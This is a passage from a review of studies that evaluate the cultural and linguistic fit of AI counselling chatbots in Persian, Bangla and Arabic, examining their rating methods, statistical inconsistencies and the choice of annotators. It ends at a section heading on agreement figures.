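| HamRaz | 2.85 | 9.31 or 9.55 |
| Scripts only | 1.84 | 8.06 |
| Two agents without a script | 1.58 | 8.03 |

HamRaz did best on both, but its creators did the rating. They had hoped to recruit a licensed clinical psychologist but could not. They rated the sessions separately and checked their ratings against each other, but they don't report a measure of agreement or say whether they knew which model had produced each session.

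The relationship score of 2.85 is close to the maximum of 3. If the raters used whole numbers, at least 85% of their ratings must have been the top mark, so there was little room for scores to improve. One item asks whether the psychologist's expressions reflect "true feelings", which is hard to apply to a language model.

HamRaz's general score is 9.31 in the comparison with scripts and 9.55 in the comparison with improvised sessions. Abbasi and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have rated the HamRaz sessions again for each comparison, but then the relationship score would probably have changed too, and it is 2.85 in both tables. A typing error is at least as likely. HamRaz leads by more than a point with either figure.

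Neither set of ratings has an item for cultural fit. The closest item is fluency, which the researchers define as correct grammar and natural language. A therapist who warmly advised the woman with the unwanted suitor to leave home, in fluent Persian, could score high on every item even if the advice didn't fit her culture.

The comparison can't show the effect of culture either, because all three sets of training data were in Persian and apparently drew on profiles of Iranian clients. They differed mainly in how models wrote the dialogue. The results suggest that refining a script works better than using the script alone or improvising, at least in the developers' opinion. Abbasi and colleagues also conclude that the results show the value of culturally grounded data, but testing that would require a version of HamRaz made without the instructions about Iranian norms.

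### How PsychoLexTherapy writes a reply

Abbasi and Naderi (2025), in *PsycholexTherapy*, wanted a system that would never send private messages to an outside server, so they considered only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To choose one, they tested several models on 3,430 multiple-choice questions in Persian from psychology entrance exams, recruitment tests and other sources, including some that GPT-4o wrote. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered 50.4% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A version nearly twice the size scored 55.2%, but they chose the smaller one because it needs less computing power.

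When someone sends a message, a selector picks one of three therapies. The model then works through a fixed series of steps before it writes the reply:

- **Cognitive behavioural therapy:** The model looks for distorted thoughts, infers the feelings and behaviour they lead to, and proposes more balanced thoughts and practical steps.
- **Reality therapy:** This approach stresses choice and responsibility. The model identifies what the person needs, judges whether their present behaviour helps, and suggests alternatives.
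- **Person-centred therapy:** The model reflects the person's feelings and asks an open question.

The selector could affect cultural fit before the model starts writing. Its rules send messages that express explicit hopelessness to CBT. If it classified the message about the unwanted suitor that way, the model would start by trying to identify distorted thoughts. But the woman has no income, so a belief that she can't simply leave home would be realistic. A reality therapy reply might treat her as responsible for choices she doesn't have. A person-centred reply could include a question about what she meant by her heart going cold, but the system has no tested way of recognising a crisis.

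Abbasi and Naderi compared their system with four simpler ones. The first used a simple prompt for a warm, culturally sensitive reply, and the second added the selector to it. The third, "Empathy Chain", made the model reason about emotions and their causes before replying. In the fourth, "Empathic Agents", agents argued for different therapies and another agent combined their ideas.

GPT-5 scored replies to the forum questions on nine criteria. Three graduate students in psychology, who didn't know which system had written which reply, ranked the five replies to each question from best (1) to worst (5). The recalculated column shows the average of the nine published scores.

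| System | Cultural fit, GPT-5 | Overall mean, printed | Overall mean, recalculated | Students' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 4.42 | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Simple prompt with selector | 5.62 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.20 |
| Empathy Chain | 2.92 | 6.19 | 2.23 | 3.16 |
| Empathic Agents | 6.88 | 6.45 | 6.46 | 2.00 |
| PsychoLexTherapy | 7.29 | 7.24 | 7.25 | 1.43 |

The rise in cultural fit from 4.42 to 7.29 is the most direct evidence on the subject in either Persian project, but GPT-5 did all the rating, and a model's judgement of cultural fit needs checking against people's. The criterion also combines Persian "cultural and linguistic norms", so a low score could mean either unsuitable advice or awkward wording.

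The students used the same criteria as a guide but gave each reply a single overall rank. Abbasi and Naderi write that the students preferred PsychoLexTherapy partly for its cultural grounding, but the ranks don't include the students' reasons. Psychologists had answered questions on the same sites, and their answers would have been a good standard of comparison, but neither project compared the models' replies with them.

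### Errors in the published scores

The printed mean of 6.19 for Empathy Chain can't be right, because its highest score on any criterion is 3.95. The correct figure puts it last instead of third. The students and GPT-5 agreed on the best two systems, but GPT-5 rated Empathy Chain clearly below the two simple prompts, while the students placed all three almost level. Abbasi and Naderi nonetheless call the students' rankings fully consistent with GPT-5's scores.

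GPT-5's scale is also unclear. Abbasi and Naderi describe it as running from 1 to 10 in one place and as having five points in another. Scores above 8 don't fit a five-point scale, and two scores of 0.42 are impossible on any scale that starts at 1. Both make sense if GPT-5 rated replies from 1 to 5 and the researchers converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 10:

converted score = 2.5 × (rating − 1)

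The printed scores support this explanation and suggest a very small sample. Each point from GPT-5 adds 2.5 to the converted total, so an average of 12 ratings can change only in steps of 2.5/12, or about 0.208. Of the 45 printed scores, 37 lie within 0.01 of a multiple of that step, while only four or five would by chance. If GPT-5 had scored replies to all 4,000 questions, the averages would not cluster around these multiples.

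Abbasi and Naderi don't give the number of replies scored, so this is an inference. If it is correct, cultural fit rose from about 2.8 to 3.9 on the original five-point scale. PsychoLexTherapy's lead over Empathic Agents in cultural fit would then amount to only two points in total across 12 replies.

The students' ranks have a different problem. The five printed mean ranks add up to 13.04, but without ties they must add up to 15, because the ranks of five replies are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 in total.

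Ties could explain the shortfall, although Abbasi and Naderi say they didn't allow them. If a student put PsychoLexTherapy first, Empathic Agents second and the other three joint third, the ranks would be 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 12. Ranks without ties add up to 15, so a mix of the two could average 13.04, and the three weaker systems do have nearly the same mean rank. A calculation or typing error is also possible. The students' preference for PsychoLexTherapy is so large that it would probably remain after a correction, but the order of the bottom three means little. Abbasi and Naderi don't report how many questions the students ranked or how closely they agreed.

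### Longer conversations

For multi-turn conversations, Abbasi and Naderi used a collection called PsychoLexDialogue. It appears to be HamRaz under another name, or a closely related collection. Both collections have 3,400 sessions of 10 to 14 turns in 16 categories, and both papers illustrate the client profiles with the same question about stubbornness.

The counts of emotions match too, but two labels have changed. The emotion that appears 678 times is "concern" in HamRaz and "worry" in PsychoLexTherapy, and the two words mean much the same. The one that appears 266 times is "disappointment" in HamRaz and "hopelessness" in PsychoLexTherapy. The Persian word *na-omidi* can mean either, which may explain the new label. The difference matters in counselling because hopelessness can be a warning sign of suicide.

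The researchers tested their system with and without a memory that summarises what the client has said into a profile. They compared it with a plain prompt that received the whole conversation so far, also with and without this memory. GPT-5 gave all the scores, this time apparently out of 10:

| System | Cultural fit | Fluency | Average of 14 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.0 | 3.1 | 5.43 |
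| Plain prompt with memory | 8.4 | 4.2 | 6.34 |
| PsychoLexTherapy without memory | 8.6 | 5.6 | 6.99 |
| PsychoLexTherapy with memory | 9.0 | 7.3 | 8.14 |

Cultural fit rose by only one point because replies to the plain prompt already scored 8.0. Yet GPT-5 gave those replies only 3.1 for fluency. A Persian speaker would be unlikely to find the manner of a reply so suitable when its language was that unnatural. GPT-5 may have based its cultural-fit scores mainly on the content of the advice.

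Memory raised PsychoLexTherapy's fluency score from 5.6 to 7.3, although remembering facts about a client shouldn't by itself improve grammar. A small model may write worse when given a long transcript, in which case a short summary would help. Alternatively, GPT-5's overall preference for some conversations may have raised their marks on every measure. No human rated these conversations, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

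Abbasi and Naderi acknowledge that model-written sessions may contain artificial stylistic patterns, and that different prompts could change the results. They also note that the system's memory can't resolve conflicting information. If the woman with the unwanted suitor later changed her mind about him, the system might keep advising her as if she were still determined to refuse him. They did not measure symptoms or the relationship between client and therapist, and they describe the system as a research prototype.

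### Studies with Persian-speaking users

There appears to be no published study in which practising clinicians or Persian-speaking clients scored the cultural fit of a model's counselling replies. No one seems to have measured how far Iranian raters agree about such replies, scored counselling replies in Dari for cultural fit, or tested whether a better fit helps people recover. Some studies of Persian chatbots come close to one of these questions, while others measure something else. For example, *Psychological Health Chatbot, Detecting and Assisting Patients in their Path to Recovery* (Jafari, Zare and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 75.39% accuracy in detecting emotions, which doesn't show whether the chatbot's replies suit the reader.

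*From Words and Exercises to Wellness* (Elahimanesh, Salehi and colleagues, 2023) reports users' ratings of an earlier chatbot that chose its replies from a prepared collection. The chatbot was built to teach the Self-Attachment Technique, a set of exercises in which people learn to comfort an imagined childhood self. The researchers began with replies translated from English and used models to produce many variations. They also used GPT-3.5 to write examples for training the chatbot to recognise emotions, but found that these lacked common Persian expressions of feeling, so they wrote some themselves.

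For ten days, 51 volunteers from Iran, Afghanistan and the diaspora used the chatbot. On average, they gave it 7.34 out of 10 for empathy and 6.78 for understanding their emotions. About a quarter of the users gave a score of 5 or lower on each question. Users could choose between formal and informal Persian, and three praised this in their comments. The questionnaire had no question about cultural fit.

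A later version used GPT-4o. Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Matters*, randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three chatbots for eight days. One chatbot used several agents to guide the user through the stages of the technique and had a long-term memory. Another had the same knowledge and instructions in a single prompt, and the last was a general companion with no knowledge of the technique. Users rated them from 1 to 5:

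| | Several agents | Single prompt | General companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (p = 0.0018). Naturalness ratings are the closest measure of linguistic fit from Persian-speaking users of a therapeutic chatbot, but they may have little to do with Persian wording, since GPT-4o wrote the replies in all three groups from English instructions. The groups differed most visibly in message length, which averaged about 230 characters for the chatbot with several agents, 409 for the single prompt and 635 for the general companion. Users may have found shorter messages more natural because people talk in short turns. The companion's slightly higher empathy score suggests that a reply can seem caring without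 seeming natural, though that difference could be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers from the general population, and 71% already knew language models well. Elahimanesh and colleagues did not ask whether the advice suited the users' families or circumstances, and did not measure clinical outcomes.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) measured symptoms in 60 women living in Afghanistan. Twenty women chatted for an hour with ordinary GPT-4, another 20 chatted with a version instructed to listen supportively, avoid pushy questions and respect the women's choices, and the remaining 20 waited. All 60 completed a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 42, before the chats and a week afterwards.

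| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive version | 19.65 | 17.05 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 |

The improvement with the supportive version and the worsening with ordinary GPT-4 were both statistically significant. The supportive group started with the highest average and the GPT-4 group with the lowest, so part of each change may be regression to the mean. The women also rated the supportive version higher for responding with comfort and encouragement. Two of the researchers, both Afghan, had reviewed the chatbot's replies for cultural and linguistic suitability, but the participants did not rate this.

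The instructions changed several things at once, so the study can't show whether cultural fit made the difference. All the conversations were in English, and the researchers excluded 184 applicants whose English wasn't good enough, so the results provide little evidence about Afghan women who would need a chatbot to reply in Dari.

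## Rated counselling replies in Bangla and Arabic

Unlike the two Persian projects, the Bangla study *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with psychologists' replies. The researchers collected 625 requests for help in Bangladesh. Psychologists answered some, language models answered the rest, and another model scored the replies on criteria that included cultural appropriateness. In an earlier Arabic study, researchers counted the mistakes in ChatGPT's replies instead of scoring them.

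### The Bangla cases and criteria

Faria and colleagues took 135 cases from *Ami Akhon Ki Korbo* ("What do I do now?"), a television programme in which psychologists answer viewers' questions. Another 50 came from a questionnaire for students at a private university, and the remaining 440 came from public posts in five Facebook groups. One published case resembles the invented message about the unwanted suitor. The writer lives in Dhaka, works for an NGO and isn't ready to marry, but fears being thrown out of the family home for refusing.

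Annotators turned regional expressions, abbreviations and emojis into standard Bangla. They also used Google Translate on English posts and on Bangla typed in Latin letters, and native speakers checked the results. The models therefore didn't receive the dialect and mixed language of real messages. Some cases may not be from Bangladesh. In one, a woman describes a miscarriage at Christmas in 2019. She may belong to the country's small Christian minority, but the post could also have been translated from one written elsewhere.

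Two licensed clinical psychologists wrote replies to 188 cases. The other 437 replies came from GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Emotional sensitivity and empathy: whether the reply recognises the person's feelings and responds warmly, without judging.
- Cultural appropriateness: whether the advice and wording suit Bangladeshi norms, values and ways of speaking. A 5 means that the reply fits seamlessly, a 3 that parts of it feel foreign, and a 1 that it may confuse or offend.
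- Linguistic clarity and coherence: whether the Bangla is fluent, grammatical and well organised.
- Ethical soundness and psychological safety: whether the reply avoids diagnoses, distressing language and harmful advice, and respects the person's own choices.

Faria and colleagues call the combination of this scoring and checks by psychologists G-REFS (Grok 4-Based Response Evaluation and Scoring Framework). Its cultural criterion also partly measures linguistic fit, because unfamiliar phrasing lowers the score even when the advice is suitable.

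| Average score | Empathy | Cultural appropriateness | Clarity | Ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The psychologists and every model scored lowest on cultural appropriateness and highest on clarity, which suggests that Grok 4 marks cultural appropriateness more strictly. The gap between the psychologists' scores and each model's is therefore a better guide to the models' weaknesses. For all three models, this gap was 0.2 points wider on cultural appropriateness than on empathy, and 0.4 points wider than on clarity. The models seem to be particularly weak in cultural fit, but less so than their raw scores suggest.

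The gap was widest for cases about self-destructive thoughts, where the psychologists averaged 4.8 for cultural appropriateness, Gemini 3.7, Claude 3.2 and GPT-4o mini 3.1. In a published example, a parent describes an 18-year-old son who has left school, smokes cannabis and avoids the family. The parent fears that the son wants to end his life and can't get him to see a doctor. The gap was much narrower for cases about loneliness, where the psychologists averaged 4.5 and the models 4.0 to 4.2.

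### Is the comparison with psychologists fair?

The collection has one reply for each case, so the psychologists and the models seem to have answered different cases. Faria and colleagues don't say that they assigned the cases at random, and the psychologists may have had easier ones. The samples for some topics are also small. A later check covered only 28 model replies about self-destructive thoughts, so GPT-4o mini's 3.1 may come from nine or ten replies if the three models contributed equally.

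The psychologists' replies had an advantage because the two psychologists reviewed them and revised any that were too prescriptive, ambiguous or potentially harmful. The models' replies were also revised, but their published scores must include replies that had not yet been revised. The study's rules allowed a reply into the collection only if its four scores averaged at least 4. If the average was between 2.5 and 4, annotators edited the reply under the psychologists' supervision, and Grok 4 scored it again. If the average was below 2.5, the model wrote a new reply.

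GPT-4o mini's four scores average 3.9 overall and 3.5 on self-destructive thoughts. Some of its replies on that topic must therefore have scored below 4, so the main comparison is between revised replies from psychologists and at least some unrevised replies from models. Two of the revised model replies printed in the study averaged 4.7 and 4.9, about the same as the psychologists' replies.

Annotators had to revise 33% of GPT-4o mini's replies, 32% of Claude's and 29% of Gemini's. For replies about self-destructive thoughts, the shares were 41%, 39% and 35%. After revision, 96% of replies from GPT-4o mini and Claude met the standard, but only 92% of Gemini's did, although Gemini had started with the best scores. Faria and colleagues don't explain this reversal. They conclude that expert review substantially improved the replies, but Grok 4 also scored the revised versions. The results show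 that editors could raise the scores Grok 4 gave, but they are weaker evidence that a Bangladeshi reader would prefer the edited replies.

Grok 4's instructions describe the text it is scoring as "LLM-generated". Faria and colleagues don't report whether it received the same instructions for the psychologists' replies. If it did, those replies were mislabelled. If it didn't, the different instructions may have revealed which replies came from people. Either could have affected the gap.

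The four scores may not be separate judgements either. In one case, a person who has lost a job hides it from their parents by leaving home every dawn to sit at the railway station. Each time they return, they stand at the door and decide whether to go in or leave for ever. A model replied that losing a job is very common, the person should quickly find another, and time will put everything right. The reply is dismissive and misses a possible hint of suicide, but its Bangla is plain and correct. Grok 4 still gave it 1.0 for clarity, the score for incoherent text.

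In all eight topics, the psychologists' average score for cultural appropriateness is exactly 0.1 below their average for empathy, and their average for safety equals the one for empathy. Separate judgements would rarely produce such a regular pattern, so a low cultural score may partly reflect Grok 4's low rating of the reply as a whole.

### Prompting with examples and steps

The models wrote these replies with a prompt that Faria and colleagues call the Role-Playing Reflective Chain-of-Thought Advisory Framework (RP-RCAF). The prompt contains an instruction to act as a compassionate adviser, replies written by the psychologists, and steps to follow before answering. In cases of sexual abuse, the steps include identifying the person's feelings and the social pressures on them, suggesting ways to cope, and mentioning the police only if the person seems ready.

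Faria and colleagues compared this prompt with a plain one and with one that only added the psychologists' examples. The table shows the scores for cultural appropriateness:

| | Plain prompt | Examples only | RP-RCAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The examples alone produced at least half of each gain. Clarity improved by only 0.2 or 0.3 points because it was already at least 4.0 with the plain prompt. Typing a problem into a chatbot is closer to the plain prompt, with which the models scored 1.4 to 1.8 points below the psychologists on cultural appropriateness. The main comparison understates that gap because the models had psychologists' replies to imitate.

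The gain from RP-RCAF may partly reflect how the replies were scored. The prompt asks for validation of feelings, culturally sensitive language and psychological safety, which Grok 4 was also instructed to reward. It is also unclear who did the scoring, because the text attributes the scores to G-REFS but a chart caption calls them human evaluations.

One published reply is to a student who was groped by a man on a crowded street as she walked home in a sari, and who expects people to blame her clothes. The reply begins by saying that her story made the speaker very sad, which is natural wording in Bangla but misleading when it comes from a program. It tells her that she was not at fault, explains that freezing or running away can be a form of self-protection, and criticises the social attitudes behind such blame. It recommends a psychologist but can't suggest where to find one, because the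 prompt forbids naming organisations or giving phone numbers.

### Agreement between Grok 4 and psychologists

Psychologists checked Grok 4's scores by rating 439 model replies on the same criteria without seeing those scores. Faria and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation between replies with the disagreement between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means almost none.

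The overall ICC was 0.71. It ranged by criterion from 0.76 for clarity to 0.66 for cultural appropriateness, and by topic from 0.75 for loneliness to 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts. The lowest ICC among the 32 combinations of topic and criterion was 0.52, for the cultural appropriateness of replies about self-destructive thoughts. Grok 4's scores are therefore least dependable where the study found its most striking gap, 4.8 against 3.1.

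Faria and colleagues don't report the psychologists' average scores or which version of the ICC they used. Some versions ignore a constant difference, so if Grok 4 had given every reply one point less than a psychologist did, the ICC could still be 1. They also don't report a similar check for the psychologists' own replies. The ICC is reasonable evidence that Grok 4 can rank model replies about everyday problems, but it isn't enough to confirm the size of the gap between models and psychologists.

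Grok 4's performance also does not show that other models could do the same job in Bangla. When Xu and Abdullah had models compare the severity of two patients' depression, 77% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's errors in Bangla, but none of its errors in English, mixed up patients from different levels of severity.

### Counting ChatGPT's errors in Arabic

*Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* (Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 43 queries from six consultations in Saudi Arabic on an online mental health forum. The replies date from September 2023, so the results can't be used to estimate the error rates of current models.

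They sorted the errors with an existing scheme for chatbots. It is based partly on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers in a conversation try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. The scheme also ranks types of error by whether they would break down the conversation:

| Effect on the conversation | Errors | Types |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | 70 | Grammar and spelling (34), repetition (30), lack of social awareness (6) |
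| Possible breakdown | 27 | Contradicting the user (9), ignoring a question (7), ignoring expectations (4), ambiguous wording (4), lack of common sense (2), self-contradiction (1) |
| Breakdown | 5 | Wrong information (4), meaningless words (1) |

Several errors came from English. For "professional", ChatGPT used *muhtarif*, which sounds awkward in Arabic when it refers to a psychologist. The word "mental" led to a more serious error. English speakers use it for anything from anxiety to hallucinations, but Arabic psychology uses *nafsi* for conditions such as anxiety and depression, and *aqli* for symptoms of psychosis. ChatGPT used *aqli* to describe the possible effects of suddenly stopping antidepressants. An Arabic reader could understand this as a warning of psychosis, and might be frightened about a medicine they already take.

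Al-Otaibi and colleagues counted this as wrong information, one of the error types that cause a breakdown. Such errors made up 4.9% of all errors, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 had the potential to provide effective support. Serious errors were more frequent when measured against replies, with five in 43 replies, or about one for every nine. The 4.9% figure would also fall if ChatGPT had made more spelling mistakes, even with the same number of serious errors.

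An error's severity depended on its type, regardless of how it might affect the reader. ChatGPT advised Saudi women to avoid alcohol, which is prohibited in the kingdom and which they generally do not drink. This advice could offend them, but it was counted as harmless to the conversation. When a user misspelt escitalopram, an antidepressant, ChatGPT repeated a version of the wrong name. The coders recorded this as a spelling error, which was also counted as harmless to the conversation, although a safe reply would have asked which medicine the user meant.

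The two coders, a linguist and a psycholinguist, had a kappa of 0.77, but the first found 88 errors and the second about 100, partly because only the second counted repeated examples of the same mistake. Some errors also depended on interpretation. ChatGPT wished one user comfort and *taslim*, acceptance of what is good for them. Al-Otaibi and colleagues translated this as submission to God and considered it impolite, although the Arabic sentence doesn't name God and other readers might have found it kind.

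### Later Arabic work

Most Arabic research on mental health is about detecting illness. *A Scoping Review of Arabic Natural Language Processing for Mental Health* lists 19 studies on depression and four on suicidality. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) also concerns diagnosis and does not test the quality of counselling replies. Dialects are another gap. *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage in post-conflict Arabic-speaking populations* reports that public benchmarks contain almost no Syrian Arabic.

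In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) used real crisis conversations from Sahar, a chatline for Arabic and Hebrew speakers. They trained a version of Gemma 3 on 800 Arabic chats that the volunteer counsellors had rated as effective, then compared its suggestions in 200 other chats with what the counsellors had written. In 74% of cases, an automatic classifier put the suggestion and the counsellor's message in the same category (reflecting feelings, asking for more, suggesting a step, or neutral).

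This method tests whether a suggestion resembles a local counsellor's message. A stock phrase that many counsellors use can therefore score well, and a good reply that takes a different approach scores lower. The classifier's training labels also came from a model, whose F1 score against a psychologist's labels was only 49% for suggestions. No counsellor rated the new model's suggestions, so the study gives little direct evidence that they fit Arabic speakers better.

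Demetry and colleagues had a language model and a psychologist from Syria each translate two Swedish therapy exercises into Arabic and adapt them culturally. The raters were members of the intended audience, 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees in northern Europe, including some of the second generation. Each rater read two texts, without knowing the source of either, and rated their cultural relevance on five items, for a maximum of 25 points.

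For the first text they read, raters gave the AI versions an average of 18.5 and the psychologist's versions 16.4, a statistically significant difference. One of the psychologist's two printed averages doesn't match the published test results, which imply about 16.8 overall. For the second text, the averages were 18.2 and 17.9, and the difference was not significant.

These results contrast with the psychologists' clear lead in Bangla, but the tasks were different. Demetry and colleagues tested prepared exercises, which don't require the writer to consider a particular person's family or respond to a hint of suicide. They also used only one psychologist, who finished in four and a half hours. But their design is fairer than the Bangla one, because the AI and the psychologist adapted the same material and blinded Arabic speakers rated both. A similar test with the Bangla cases would show how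 much of the psychologists' lead remains.

### What scores and error counts reveal

An error count shows where a reply goes wrong, which a single score doesn't. A developer who learns that a model uses *aqli* for every sense of "mental" can test for that mistake and try to correct it.

But a reply can contain few identifiable errors and still be useless. Under the Arabic scheme, the reply to the person at the railway station might count as one or two errors, perhaps for lacking social awareness or ignoring what the person expected. Grok 4 gave it an average of 1.8 out of 5, low enough for rejection. Longer replies also have more room for mistakes, so a detailed answer can contain more errors than a curt one even if it is more helpful.

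Under the Bangla study's rules, a reply that scored 5 for empathy, cultural appropriateness and clarity but 1 for safety would average 4 and pass the automatic stage. Psychologists then reviewed the accepted replies, but a system that relied on the average alone could approve dangerous advice. Requiring a minimum score for each criterion would prevent this.

Researchers could also combine the two methods. If raters marked the faults in each reply before scoring it, a developer could see whether to correct the wording or the advice.

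## What human annotators judge, and who they are

Scores and error counts both depend on which annotators researchers choose and what they ask those annotators to judge.

### Four questions about one reply

A model might answer the woman with the unwanted suitor in warm, colloquial Persian, telling her to be patient because her parents want the best for her. One Iranian annotator could call this appropriate in her culture, since many elders would say the same, and another could confirm that it sounds natural. A psychologist could call it unhelpful, or even dangerous, because it ignores her remark that her heart has gone cold from life. The woman herself might prefer it to a reply that asks about suicide. These judgements don't contradict each other, because each person is judging something different.

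Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, asked about culture directly. They showed 24 people from eight countries the opening line of a conversation and five possible answers, and asked them to consider "the culture you grew up in" and pick the answer whose style suited it best. In one conversation, a man who failed an exam tells a friend about his new study routine, with answers ranging from proud to humble. All five carry the same message, so the choice measures style, not the quality of advice. It isn't clear whose norms the choices represent, because the instructions concern a whole culture, but Havaldar and colleagues describe the choices as depending on each annotator's personal norms. Someone who left a strict family might pick one answer to suit the culture they grew up in and another to suit their own norms.

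Studies often ask annotators to judge naturalness together with other qualities. For *TalkFa*, Jamshidi and colleagues asked native speakers to give model-generated dialogues a single overall grade from A to E, covering fluency, coherence, relevance, naturalness and cultural plausibility.

Researchers who ask whether a reply would help often leave out culture. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), six licensed clinicians compared pairs of replies to 100 patients' questions. They judged safety, empathy, trust, listening, patient autonomy and encouragement to change, but not cultural fit, and separately gave an overall preference. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) covers several languages. Its human raters judged six items, including naturalness and how far the reply validated the person's feelings, but none was about culture.

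Annotators can easily say which reply they prefer, but their preferences are hard to interpret. For *CounselPlex* (2026), five people compared the same 20 pairs of spoken counselling replies from two systems. They chose CounselPlex 52 times and the other system 33 times, with 15 ties, and those who preferred CounselPlex mostly cited its coherence and naturalness. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 Australians compared two summaries of a medical consultation. They used different, sometimes competing, criteria to decide which summary captured the main issues and which they would rather receive. A developer who trains a model on preferences may therefore improve its wording but learn little about whether its advice suits the people who receive it.

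### Who counts as a member of the culture

Researchers set very different entry requirements for raters:

| Study | Who may rate |
|---|---|
| *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) | Native speakers with ten years' residence and two native parents living in the country |
| *JuICE* (2026) | Native speakers who have spent at least half their life in the country |
| *CULEMO* (2025) | People now living in the country, whom the researchers assume to be native or to have adopted its culture |
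| *CulturALL* (2026) | Native speakers, or near-native speakers with more than five years of residence and study |

These rules would admit different people to a Persian panel. A woman born in Mashhad to parents who fled Kabul could rate for Iran under the half-a-lifetime rule, but not under the rule about parents. An Iranian who moved to Toronto at 25 would qualify under the half-a-lifetime rule until age 50, but would fail the residence test of *CULEMO* on arrival in Canada. Researchers also don't always follow their own rules. The annotator for Japanese in *CulturALL* was a Chinese volunteer who had studied the language for ten years and lived in Japan for one.

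Living abroad can change what a rater notices. In situations that call for taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, people who learned Persian from their families abroad gave the expected reply much less often than native speakers did. A diaspora panel might therefore accept replies that a panel in Tehran would reject. Havaldar and colleagues recruited two of their three Chinese raters and two of their three Korean raters at an American university.

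Annotators who live in a country know its current prices, laws and family expectations better than those who have left, but they may be less free to say what they think. *ParsCN* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) contains 1,100 hateful posts in Persian, each paired with a reply that challenges it. One post, classed as political hate speech, calls people "savages" for attacking others over a hijab, and the reply asks the writer to stop cursing. A government supporter, a protester in Tehran and an exile might disagree about whether the post is hateful, and only the exile could publicly defend it without much risk.

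Iranians, Afghans and Tajiks all speak Persian, but they are not interchangeable as raters. A hospital is *bimarestan* in Iran and usually *shafakhana* in Afghanistan, so an Iranian could mark an ordinary Dari reply as odd. Tajiks write the language in Cyrillic script. *TalkFa* covers mainly standard Iranian Persian, and Jamshidi and colleagues leave Dari and Tajik for future work. *ParsCN* includes hatred of Afghan immigrants, but Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity don't report having an Afghan rater. Such a rater might judge the replies by whether they would comfort the people under attack.

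Age, sex and region matter within a country too. Of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators in *JuICE*, 13 were men and ten were under 25. They may know student life in Dhaka well but have little experience of refusing a husband or arranging a daughter's marriage. Some Indian projects recruited more widely. *TALES* (2025) used 108 annotators from 71 regions and treated their lived experience as expertise, and *DIWALI* (2025) developed its rating instructions with annotators from different parts of India.

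In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) compared how group members and outsiders judge distress. They collected 9,587 judgements from 321 Americans on posts from six Reddit communities, including forums for veterans, mothers and non-binary people. Members knew where a post came from, while outsiders saw only the text. The odds that a rater agreed with the group's overall judgement were 1.18 times as high for members as for outsiders. If outsiders agreed 70% of the time, for example, members would agree about 73% of the time.

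The effect was modest and varied between communities. The study also didn't separate belonging to a group from knowing the source of the post, so it is unclear which mattered. An American veteran and an American civilian may also differ less than an Iranian and an American do. Still, the result is a reason to measure the effect of a rater's background before assuming it is large.

### Clinicians, students and clients

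Trained clinicians can still disagree when they rate model replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 replies on eight factors. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor agreement. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where developers most need reliable ratings.

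The two psychologists in the Bangla study agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.83. But Faria and colleagues calculated that figure on replies the same two psychologists had written, and then had them settle their differences by discussion. Two colleagues judging each other's work probably share more assumptions than three psychiatrists judging a machine's. The two statistics also measure agreement differently, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself of a real difference in agreement.

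Experts can disagree for good reasons. In one case from *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), two clinical experts chose different replies to the same client. One wanted the therapist to guide the client gradually instead of answering too early. The other was concerned about blurring the boundary between therapist and client. A third expert could break the tie, but that would not make either concern mistaken.

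Clinicians notice different problems in a reply than clients and other lay people do. A psychologist can recognise an unsafe suggestion that a client finds comforting, while a client may know that the suggested clinic is unaffordable or that her brother reads her phone. For this reason, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) supplements users' preferences with codes from two clinically trained annotators. In the PsychoLexTherapy study, psychology students ranked the Persian replies. Such students have some training, but they usually have neither a clinician's experience nor the client's problem. A reliable test of counselling replies would need judgements from both clinicians and people like the intended clients, reported separately.

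### Agreement figures from TalkFa and ParsCN

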